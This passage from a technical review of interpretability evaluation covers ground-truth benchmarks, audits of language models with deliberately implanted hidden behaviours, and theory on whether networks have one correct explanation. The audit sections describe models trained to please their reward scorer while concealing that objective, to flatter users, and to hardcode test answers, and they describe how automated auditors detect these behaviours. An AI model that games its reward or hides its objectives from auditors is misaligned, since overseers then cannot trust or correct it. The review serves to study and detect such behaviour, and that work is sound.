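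To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the mistake appeared on both sets of inputs. They left the circuits unchanged but restored some of the outside signals to their values in the intact network. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of signals and counted a success only if the same selection corrected the ranking on both sets of inputs. They succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 47 of the 50 from InterpBench. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough.

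This is good evidence that the replaced signals contributed to the mistakes. Its strength depends partly on how often the same search would overturn a correct ranking, since one of 50 attempts could succeed by chance. Restored signals can also supply information that the circuit could not compute itself, so Geng and colleagues do not propose restoration as a new way to score circuits.

Their "better" circuit is also better only in its behaviour. On all ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits that EAP-IG found matched the whole network's answers, on average, at least as often as the known circuit did. So behaviour is also an imperfect guide to the mechanism, unless more than one circuit can be correct. InterpBench allows a more direct check by counting how many of the known edges each circuit contains.

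*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared the circuits that EAP-IG and another method, relevance patching, found in ordinary language models, using an overlap score that is 1 for identical circuits. The two methods' circuits for the same task scored 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks scored 0.56, so the choice of method mattered more than the choice of task. Because these models have no known circuit to check against, it is hard to tell which method is more accurate.

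### Comparison with prior-knowledge training

In prior-knowledge training, the builder doesn't know which components hold the injected knowledge. Compiled and semi-synthetic networks fill this gap. If two methods select different attention heads in an InterpBench network, a researcher can tell from the program which selection is right.

This approach requires someone to write the program first, and most of the programs in these benchmarks do simple things such as reversing a sequence or counting letters. Nobody knows how to write a short RASP program that recognises a handwritten 4. Prior-knowledge training needs only pictures with detailed labels, so it can produce test cases for tasks that people can label but can't program.

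Interchange intervention training can enforce only distinctions that affect the network's output. A researcher could assign the digit to a layer of the even/odd LeNet, then train the network so that swapping that layer's activations between pictures has the right effect. But a layer that encoded only whether the digit was even would also give the right output after every swap. Tracr has a similar limitation. It merges consecutive operations at the same position, so a program that computed the digit and then its parity would become a single lookup table from input to parity.

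The algorithm loss from Tracr-Injection compares activations instead of answers, so it could force the layer to encode the digit, but it would not force the network to use the digit. A researcher could make the digit matter by adding a second output that depends on it, such as whether it is greater than four. The layer would then have to distinguish a 4 from an 8, though it could still treat a 6 and an 8 alike. Each further output would separate more digits, until the network was again doing something close to the prior task.

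## Behaviours implanted in large language models

To test interpretability methods on behaviours that nobody can write as a short program, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, researchers train the behaviour into a language model. They then see whether an auditor who doesn't know what they implanted can find it. They call the trained model a model organism, by analogy with the animals that biologists breed for experiments.

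Marks and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to please the automated system that scored its answers, and not to admit that this was its objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. But each team can take such a test only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, and four teams are too few to compare many tools.

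### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with a language model that can repeat an audit as often as needed. As targets, they trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. Each copy has one of 14 behaviours. For example, one flatters every user, one gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, and one fakes solutions to impossible coding problems by hardcoding the test answers.

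Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some copies of the model on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown it. They then trained every model not to admit its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger form of this training. With fourteen behaviours, these combinations produced 56 models.

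The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model judged the guesses, and the audit succeeded if at least one was correct. Each set of tools was tested in 896 audits, 16 per target model.

An auditor could guess some behaviours correctly just by listing common chatbot faults, so the differences in success rate between tools are more informative than the rates themselves.

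| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion, many prompts | The target continues raw text | 58.0% |
| User sampling, many prompts | The target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, many prompts | The target continues an answer whose first words are fixed | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | The auditor reads reports from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
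| Honesty steering | The tool adds an "honesty" direction to the activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only prompts and outputs. In each, a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts and returns all the responses. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques scored 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than ordinary chat.

Five tools read or changed the target's activations. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against admission, the auditor averaged 46.9% with these tools, compared with 40.2% with chat alone. On the corresponding models that had learned from conversations, the difference was about one point. On models with the stronger training, the auditor did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

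This doesn't mean that the tools misread the activations. An implanted behaviour appears in the model's answers, unlike the difference between a PKT network and its control, so an auditor may be able to find it without looking inside the model.

The success of the best tool, text completion, also depended heavily on how the behaviour was implanted. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits on the two groups of document-trained models. Since all four groups are the same size, the overall figure of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on the two conversation-trained groups. Raw text resembles the training documents in format, which probably helps the target model reproduce their content.

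User sampling, in which the model writes a user's message, also revealed training data. The model that favoured Anthropic's researchers invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the auditor to the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits on the models with the weaker training. User sampling is a good way to find a hidden behaviour, but it recovers what was in the training data and doesn't show how the model produces the behaviour.

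### When evidence doesn't help the auditor

The auditor failed to use good evidence that some tools produced, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. In two thirds of the audits that offered the simple version of text completion, the auditor never tried it.

Other tools distracted the auditor. Models under honesty steering often confessed to faults they did not have, and the auditor pursued these false leads. With Petri's summaries, it found the behaviour "defers to users even when they're wrong" in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17. But it found a concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60, because it relied on the summaries and asked fewer questions of its own.

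The auditor also had trouble turning clues into hypotheses. One of its tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can label. On the model that hardcoded test answers, the tool found a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". Although this was a strong hint, the auditor asked generic questions about puzzles and code. On a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the same tool raised the auditor's success from 1 of 16 audits to 8 of 16.

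The success rates therefore measure a tool and an auditor together. Sheshadri and colleagues also told a language model what the hidden behaviour was and asked it to judge whether individual tool outputs were strong evidence for it. This is a fairer test of an explanation method, but clues are easier to recognise when you know the answer. A more capable auditor than Claude Haiku 4.5 might close some of the gap.

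### Traces of the implanting

An explanation method can also succeed on these models for the wrong reason. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 models with implanted behaviours or beliefs to the same models before fine-tuning. They ran both versions on 10,000 passages of web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

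$$\bar\delta_j = \operatorname{mean}\left(h_j^{\text{tuned}} - h_j^{\text{original}}\right)$$

Here $h_j$ is the activation vector at token $j$ in the middle layer. The researchers translated the difference $\bar\delta_j$ into words and also added it to the activations while the model generated text. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary". When they asked this model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, adding the difference made it write about a method for baking cakes.

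An auditor who had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the 33 models. The figure was 82% for an auditor who had the results but could ask no questions, and 39% for one who could ask 50 questions but did not have the results.

These figures count any grade of at least 2 out of 5. For the 20 models with false beliefs, the auditor could earn a 2 by naming the topic, such as cake baking, without identifying any false fact. With the activation results, the auditor earned a 4 or higher on only 30% of the models, compared with 1% without them.

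Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by representing "cake" all the time, whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the part of the tuned model's activations that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's:

$$\tilde h = P h^{\text{original}} + (I-P)h^{\text{tuned}}$$

The matrix $P$ keeps only the component along $\bar\delta$, and $I-P$ keeps the rest. Replacing activations along $\bar\delta$ made predictions worse on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested. In two of them, it made predictions better on ordinary text, as the overfitting explanation implies. In the third, replacing activations along other directions was also disruptive, so the result on ordinary text is hard to interpret.

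The trace therefore affects the model's output, but it may have little to do with the mechanism behind the false beliefs. If researchers trained another copy of the model on the same number of true documents about baking, its trace would presumably also contain "culinary", even though that copy would have no false beliefs. A method that gives the same result for both copies has detected the topic of recent training.

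The copy trained on true documents would be equivalent to the control network in prior-knowledge training. The original model is a poorer control because it lacks both the false beliefs and the narrow fine-tuning.

Unwanted tendencies in real models may come from broad training. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after ordinary chat training, which covers many topics. A method that relies on such traces could therefore do well on implanted behaviours but fail on a tendency that nobody implanted. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models, which are also narrow fine-tunes, may be unrealistically easy to audit.

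### Changing how researchers implant the behaviour

One remedy is to mix ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. Minder and colleagues found that adding one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts substantially reduced the traces. With equal amounts of each, their auditor's average grade no longer exceeded 2. But one of the three models also learned the false facts less well, which may itself make them harder to detect.

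In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) separated these effects by adjusting the training until different versions of a model showed a quirk about equally often. Their models have about a billion parameters, and each has one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They compared seven training methods for each quirk.

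With the strength of the quirk held steady, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data had no consistent effect on how easily activation oracles could find the quirk. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Mixing made the quirk harder to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and about equally easy in four.

Other changes had a larger effect. Szablewski and colleagues worked the quirk into the original training data for the stage where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The resulting models were usually among the hardest to interpret. Distillation, in which a clean "student" model of a different design learns from the answers of a model that already has the quirk, was also effective and took less compute. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in students, compared with 41.1%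 in models that had learned it directly. This may be because the students never see the oddly uniform documents that the first model learned from.

The ranking of the training methods varied between quirks and between the two model designs. Chance seems an unlikely explanation, because changing the order of the training data made little difference for the baking quirk, the only one tested this way. A tool's score on models made in one way is therefore weak evidence of how it would score on models made in other ways. A model that is harder to interpret isn't necessarily more realistic, because nobody has measured how easy it is to interpret unwanted tendencies that arise on their own.

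Implanting a behaviour can also make a model harder to interpret. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 released models that had learned to answer only "yes" or "no". The models' general chat scores had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the original's. Retraining them on pairs of preferred and rejected answers repaired much of this damage. Results from the logit lens, a tool that translates activations in the middle of a model into words, improved most where general abilities did.

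Wang and colleagues then implanted biases about patients' gender, age and race in medical models, and the pattern was less clear. Models with the racial bias tended to reveal more about it when their medical accuracy was higher (a correlation of 0.49). Models with the gender bias tended to reveal less when their chat ability was better (−0.40). These correlations don't establish that the damage itself changed how readable the models were.

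They recommend averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{tuned}}$$

In a model with the age bias, lowering $q$ from 1 to 0.8 barely changed how often the bias appeared. Lowering $q$ below 0.8 weakened the bias but brought medical accuracy and reasoning style closer to the original model's.

Unlike Minder and colleagues, they advise against mixing in chat data without a specific need. In all six of their comparisons, mixing made the model's reasoning less like the original model's, for instance by adding bullet points. Their advice differs partly because their medical models had almost no activation traces for mixing to remove.

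### What the makers know

The makers of these models know the training data, but they still need to measure the behaviour, because training doesn't always produce what they intended. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller models released with AuditBench, which use Qwen3 14B instead of Llama. Only seven showed their intended behaviour in more than half of their responses to suitable prompts and clearly more often than the original model. If a model seldom shows its intended behaviour, an auditor who doesn't report it may be right.

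Training can also add behaviours that nobody intended. In an early version of AuditBench, some models finished their own answer and then wrote the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues traced this to an error in the training data, corrected it, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of responses flagged for this fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

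But as with planted cues, a complete record of the data and behaviour would not reveal the internal computation. The model that praises Anthropic's researchers could fit its training data by representing the user's employer and switching to praise when that employer is Anthropic, or by responding to phrases that are common in the researchers' messages, without representing an employer.

### Models with a known decision rule

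A more precise behaviour gives researchers more to check. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model learned a randomly generated rule that uses one to four of those pieces. For instance, the rule might be to buy a car if it is red and was built after 2015.

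They also trained a third of the models to explain their rule correctly and a third to give a false rule based on irrelevant information. The remaining third learned no explanations. This separates what a tool finds inside a model from what an auditor could learn by asking it.

Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on how much a tool can help. Let $D$ be the decisions the auditor has seen, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, and $Y$ the decision on a new case $X$. For an ideal auditor,

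$$\text{gain in accuracy from } W \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

The right-hand side depends on the mutual information between the tool's output and the new decision, given everything else the auditor has. If the auditor already has a correct and complete explanation of the rule from the model, this mutual information is zero and even a perfect tool can't help.

In the experiment, the auditor saw ten decisions and predicted others. The table shows its accuracy with different kinds of extra help:

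| Extra help | Models with correct explanations | Models with no explanations | Models with false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when the explanations were correct and hurt when they were false. Relevance patching, which uses gradients to trace a decision back to the input, helped in all three cases. Plain gradients helped somewhat less, and the other tools for examining the model's internals added almost nothing.

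For the car-buying models, Zhong and colleagues found that whether a piece of information was in the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in the relevance scores but only 2% of the variation in the logit lens scores. The logit lens scores depended much more on which piece of information was being scored. The logit lens mostly showed that the model had read about a feature such as the car's colour, whether or not that feature affected the decision.

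The rule provides exact ground truth about which inputs matter, as a planted watermark does for an image classifier. Zhong and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the models represent their rules as decision trees. A model could check the colour and the year separately and combine the results, or add up evidence from both and compare the total with a threshold. Relevance patching could rank the inputs correctly in either case.

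### Asking models about implanted preferences

Other researchers implant preferences with exact numerical weights and ask the model to report them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two models from OpenAI, to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five ways, such as floor area and ceiling height. He always preferred the flat with the higher total

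$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the flat's value on feature $i$, put on a common scale, and $w_i$ is a random weight from −100 to 100. The training data contained 50 choices per character but never the weights.

The researchers estimated the weights each model actually used from its choices between new options. In separate conversations, they asked it to report how heavily it weighted each feature. The table shows the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement:

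| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used and weights intended | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights reported and weights used | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Original model's reports and weights used | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports and weights used, after practice in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Since the original models' reports were nearly unrelated to the weights, common sense about flats cannot explain the fine-tuned models' accuracy. The models practised reporting with other characters, so they could not have memorised the answers. This practice also improved their reports about preferences the researchers had not implanted, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o.

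Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models examine anything inside themselves. Training on Macbeth's choices might have taught a model to choose like him and, separately, to describe his preferences correctly.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) investigated this in Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model. The model learned to choose according to the intended preferences long before it could report its own preferences. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

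They used these two stages as starting points for 32 pairs of models. Each pair learned the preferences of one new character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only the one built on the later stage reported its preferences accurately. The researchers then estimated how much each part of every model's newly trained weights mattered for choosing and for reporting. The similarity between the two sets of estimates averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. Accurate reporters relied most on layer 38 for both tasks, while inaccurate ones relied most on layer 49 for choosing and layer 38 for reporting.

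The researchers then switched on only the weights that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer weight matrices than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the effect. This test gives better evidence about internal computation than an audit does, because it checks whether choices and reports depend on the same weights. However, the two groups' similarity scores overlap, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model's reports are wrong.

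Models can learn a behaviour without reporting it accurately. In the same study, the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3 learned to choose well, but their reports were negatively correlated with the weights they used, and nobody has explained why. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), fine-tuning a model to leave certain ingredients out of recipes raised its compliance from 4% to 90%, but its average score for listing the forbidden ingredients fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5.

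Implanted changes can also serve as training data for an explanation method. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, fine-tuned many models in known ways and used them to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights. With the adapter added, another fine-tuned model describes how fine-tuning changed it, and in two early tests the descriptions were accurate. The adapter could learn to rely on the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves. Testing it on distilled models, or on models that learned true facts about the same topic, would help show whether it does.

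## Theory: whether a network has one correct explanation

A test against ground truth marks a method wrong when its answer differs from what the builder knows. This is fair only if the network has one correct explanation or the builder can recognise every correct one. Whether trained networks meet this condition depends partly on how "mechanism" is defined, and researchers define it differently.

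### Three definitions of mechanism

Vu and colleagues treat the mechanism as a hidden variable behind each prediction, so for them, explaining a network means sorting its inputs into groups that it processes the same way.

Other researchers look for an algorithm that the network runs. Their main theory is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use to say what it takes for a network or a brain to implement a computation. The network $N$ and the program $P$ have to respond to interventions in matching ways:

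$$\tau(\text{Run}(N_i)) = \text{Run}(P_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $N_i$ is the network after intervention $i$, $\omega(i)$ is the corresponding intervention on the program, and $\tau$ translates the network's activations into values of the program's variables. Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions, the swaps between two inputs described earlier. But *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement does not show where in the network each variable is. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, therefore assigns each variable its own group of neurons.

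In circuit research, the mechanism is a set of components that can reproduce the network's answers without the rest.

These definitions can disagree about the same network. Suppose a layer of an even/odd network has two identical neurons for each digit, which output 1 for that digit and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the even-digit neurons and the odd-digit neurons separately, then answers "even" or "odd" according to which total is larger.

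- As a hidden variable, the mechanism has five values behind "even", one per digit.
- As an algorithm, it is a single procedure that names the digit and then looks up whether it is even.
- As a circuit, it is not unique. One neuron from each pair is enough, and removing both leaves the network with no answer for that digit, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ smallest circuits.

Suppose another network has only two neurons for "even", one for 0, 6 and 8 (which have a round loop) and one for 2 and 4. It has a valid circuit and a hidden variable with two values, but it doesn't implement the digit-naming algorithm, because nothing in its activations distinguishes a 0 from a 6.

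Something similar happens in language models, where a circuit can be faithful but combine two mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B using a mixture of two tasks, addition and recalling which object is in which box. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Circuits found on one task alone failed on the other, with faithfulness of −0.17 and 0.12.

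Rai and colleagues found signs of the same problem within single tasks. They compared 136 pairs of variants of a task that differed in wording, complexity or subject. Each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. Their remedy resembles NeuCEPT because it first clusters the examples (by how much each connection matters to them) and then finds a circuit for each cluster.

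### XOR computed in two ways

Even with a fixed definition, a network can have several explanations. XOR is a function of two bits that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network can compute it with four hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(a-b), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(b-a), \quad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(a+b), \quad h_4 = \text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The network answers 1 if $h_1 + h_2 + h_3 - 2h_4$ is greater than 0.5.

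| $a, b$ | $h_1 + h_2$ | $h_3 - 2h_4$ | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we delete $h_3$ and $h_4$, the remaining neurons still get every answer right by checking for "a but not b" and "b but not a". If we delete $h_1$ and $h_2$ instead, the remaining neurons also get every answer right, but by checking for "a or b, but not both". A researcher who tests circuits by deleting the rest of the network would accept either explanation.

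Swaps are a stricter test. Suppose the input is (1, 0) and we give $h_1$ and $h_2$ the values they have on (0, 0). If the "a but not b" explanation were right, the answer would change to 0, but $h_3$ keeps it at 1. The other explanation fails in the same way. As long as we swap each route as a whole, the swaps support an explanation that includes both routes and outputs 1 when either route does.

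### How many explanations small networks have

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and had learned XOR, and they searched it in two ways.

They first ran every possible circuit without the rest of the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates. A reading counted if some division of each neuron's activations into 0s and 1s made the gates consistent with one another. The circuits had 45,543 readings in total, an average of 535.8 each.

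They then started from the algorithm, taking two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searching for groups of neurons that behaved like those gates under interchange interventions. They found 159 ways of matching gates to groups of neurons that passed every intervention, including some for each algorithm.

Across many networks trained on various logic gates, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced these counts, at least up to four gates, perhaps because fewer neurons were left over.

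A larger network, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, ended in a few layers of three neurons, and these layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. This shows that the problem persists with real pictures, but the layers were together about as small as the XOR network, so the result is little evidence about large layers.

The circuit counts partly reflect a lenient test. It counts a circuit and the same circuit with one unnecessary connection as two, and deletion cannot rule out redundant routes like those in the example above. The 159 placements are harder to dismiss because they passed the swaps.

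Méloux and colleagues consider whether this matters. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict a network's answers could likewise use any explanation that predicts them correctly, but changing the network requires more than correct predictions. If an engineer believed the "a but not b" explanation and deleted $h_1$ and $h_2$ to stop the network computing XOR, the network would still compute it.

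### When almost any algorithm fits

Information in a network is often spread over many neurons, so researchers allow themselves to recode a layer before swapping. They apply a reversible function to the activations, swap some of the recoded values, and convert the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible function is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets these conditions:

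1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for digital pictures and text.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. For every layer and every answer, some activations in that layer would produce that answer.
4. Each variable in the algorithm can have its own neuron, in an order that fits the network's layers, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
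5. The network answers every input correctly.

The swaps can use only values that arise from actual inputs (including inputs with earlier swaps), as in the tests researchers run in practice. The second condition means the recoding can recover everything about the input from any layer, and the third means it can produce whatever answer the algorithm requires.

A smaller version of an example from Geiger and colleagues shows how this can happen. A program takes three bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$, computes $B = a \oplus b$, where $\oplus$ is XOR, and outputs $B \oplus c$. A network computes the same answer in one step, in neuron $D_2 = a \oplus b \oplus c$, and outputs it. The network also has a neuron $D_1 = a \oplus b$, which no later layer uses.

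On the input (1, 0, 1), $B$ is 1 and the program outputs 0. On (0, 0, 0), $B$ is 0. If we run the program on (1, 0, 1) but set $B$ to 0, it outputs $0 \oplus 1 = 1$.

- Without recoding, we set $D_1$ to 0. The network still outputs $D_2 = 0$, so it fails the test.
- With recoding, we describe the layer by $U = D_1$ and $V = D_1 \oplus D_2$, which are both 1 on this input. We set $U$ to 0, leave $V$ at 1 and convert back, which gives $D_2 = U \oplus V = 1$. The network now outputs 1, as the program predicts.

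The same trick works for every pair of inputs, because $V$ always equals $c$. The network passes without ever using $D_1$, because the conversion back carries out the program's last step.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such recodings on real networks. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, the recodings perfectly matched an algorithm to language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. These models do not meet the fifth condition, so in practice the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers. The experiments were less worrying than the theorem in one respect, because the recodings failed on names absent from their training data. The theorem guarantees that a recoding exists, but it does not guarantee that one can be learned from examples.

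The result has a precedent in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping between physical states and computational states counts as an implementation, almost any object implements almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations. Geiger and colleagues observe that Sutter and colleagues' theorem is a stronger form of Putnam and Searle's argument, because it applies even when the causal relations match.

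For pictures that the even/odd LeNets classify correctly, the conditions seem plausible for both the PKT network and the control. If they hold, each network has a recoding that makes it match an algorithm that identifies the digit first. Causal abstraction with unrestricted recodings therefore couldn't distinguish the two networks.

### Restricting the recoding

The most common reply is to allow only linear recodings, such as rotations. This excludes the trick with $U$ and $V$, because changing $B$ from 0 to 1 has to raise $D_2$ when $c$ is 0 and lower it when $c$ is 1. But nobody knows whether networks store everything linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite several apparent exceptions. A linear search would miss a variable that a network uses but stores nonlinearly.

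Linear recodings can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding an idle neuron to a language model. The neuron records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. The model also has a direction in its activations that determines whether the next verb is "is" or "are".

Suppose the idle neuron $g$ is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", the verb direction $n$ is −0.5 for both, and the model writes "are" when $n$ is positive. We recode the pair as $g+n$ and $g-n$, then swap only $g+n$. For "man", $g+n$ is −1.5 and $g-n$ is −0.5. For "woman", $g+n$ is 0.5. Putting that 0.5 into the sentence about a man gives

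$$n = \frac{(g+n)-(g-n)}{2} = \frac{0.5-(-0.5)}{2} = 0.5$$

so the model writes "the man are". The swap makes it look as if gender controls the verb, although the model never uses $g$. In experiments with linear recodings only slightly more flexible than rotations, distributed alignment search (the method that looks for such directions) found false matches of this kind in both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

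The same error could occur with an even/odd network that encodes which digit it was given but doesn't use that information. A recoding could read the digit from directions that later layers ignore and write the result into the direction that determines the even/odd output.

### Testing on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept a permissive definition of implementation because even a strange recoding gives researchers control over the network. But they argue that not every implementation provides a good explanation. A good explanation should predict what the network will do on untested inputs or after further training.

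This requirement counts against the recodings that failed on new names. It is less effective against the idle gender neuron, which would respond just as reliably in new sentences, so the false match would probably generalise too. Further training might reveal the false match. If gender really controlled the verb, retraining the model to reverse the rule for women should be quick, whereas an idle neuron would not speed up the retraining.

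### Checking every step

Interchange interventions compare only final answers. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose four axioms that also compare the steps in between. They use two translations. One reads a value of the program from the network's activations, and the other writes such a value back as activations. Each axiom has to hold for all but a small share $\varepsilon$ of inputs:

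| Axiom | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The value read from a layer, and the value the program has computed by then |
| Component equivalence | The value read from a layer, and one program step applied to the value read from the layer before |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's answer, before and after the program replaces everything up to a layer |
| Component replaceability | The network's answer, before and after the program replaces one component |

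The prefix axioms are needed because errors can accumulate. If each of 20 components is wrong on 1% of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on up to 20%.

The axioms detect an error that swaps miss. As described earlier, the digit-naming program can pass every swap even when the layer encodes only whether the digit is even. But the program fails prefix equivalence, because no translation can recover the digit from that layer.

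However, an explanation can satisfy the four axioms even if it relies on information the network doesn't use. Suppose a layer encodes the digit in neurons that don't affect the answer, and evenness in a neuron that determines the answer. We can read the digit correctly from the layer. If the digit is 4 and we replace the layer's activations with its typical activations for a 4, we also restore the evenness neuron, so the answer stays the same. A program that names the digit therefore satisfies all four axioms, and so does one that computes evenness directly. Palumbo and colleagues describe the axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

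### Treating explanations as classes

Comparing a single network with a single explanation may be the wrong test if many networks can implement one algorithm and many explanations can fit one network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two explanations as equivalent when every network that implements one also implements the other.

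They use this idea to test whether two networks work in the same way without first explaining either. For each network, they make variants by altering components that do not affect its behaviour. They then check whether the network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, where closeness means how well a linear map can turn one set into the other. They do this for both networks, repeat it $n$ times, and count the $s$ comparisons in which the network's own variant is at least as close:

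$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the two networks work alike, the variant wins about half the time, so $s$ is close to $n$ and congruity is close to 1. If the variant always wins, $s = 2n$ and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this measure on six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. Four programs sort the list and two count its entries. They trained 100 networks for each program using the method of Gupta and colleagues. Congruity was high between networks with the same program. Between networks with different programs, it averaged 0.43 when both programs sorted and 0.01 when one sorted and the other counted, so it also reflected how similar the programs were.

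They also proved that similar activations limit how different two explanations can be:

$$d(A_1, A_2) \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{activations}} + \text{error terms}$$

Here $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure how much the networks that implement each explanation can differ. A vague explanation fits very different networks, so its $\kappa$ is large and the bound is weak.

Congruity could be another test of prior-knowledge training. A researcher could compare the PKT network with a network that is certain to use the digits, such as one that classifies the digit and then applies a fixed rule. The comparison network should start from its own random weights. If it started from the prior model, the two networks' activations might be similar only because they shared an origin.

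### What this means for injected knowledge

Knowing how a network was made rules out some explanations. No correct explanation of a compiled network can rely on a connection whose weight is zero, and no correct explanation of a semi-synthetic network can contradict the swaps used in training. The history of a PKT network rules out much less. It makes coincidence an unlikely explanation for clusters of digits in the network's layers, but it is compatible with almost any account of how the network classifies a picture as "even".

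So a method that reports something other than the injected knowledge may be right, as in the earlier example where 0 and 6 shared a mechanism. Suppose a method divides a PKT network's even digits into two clusters, 0, 6 and 8 in one and 2 and 4 in the other. If the digits are equally common, the cluster entropy is

$$0.6\log_2 3 + 0.4\log_2 2 \approx 1.35 \text{ bits}$$

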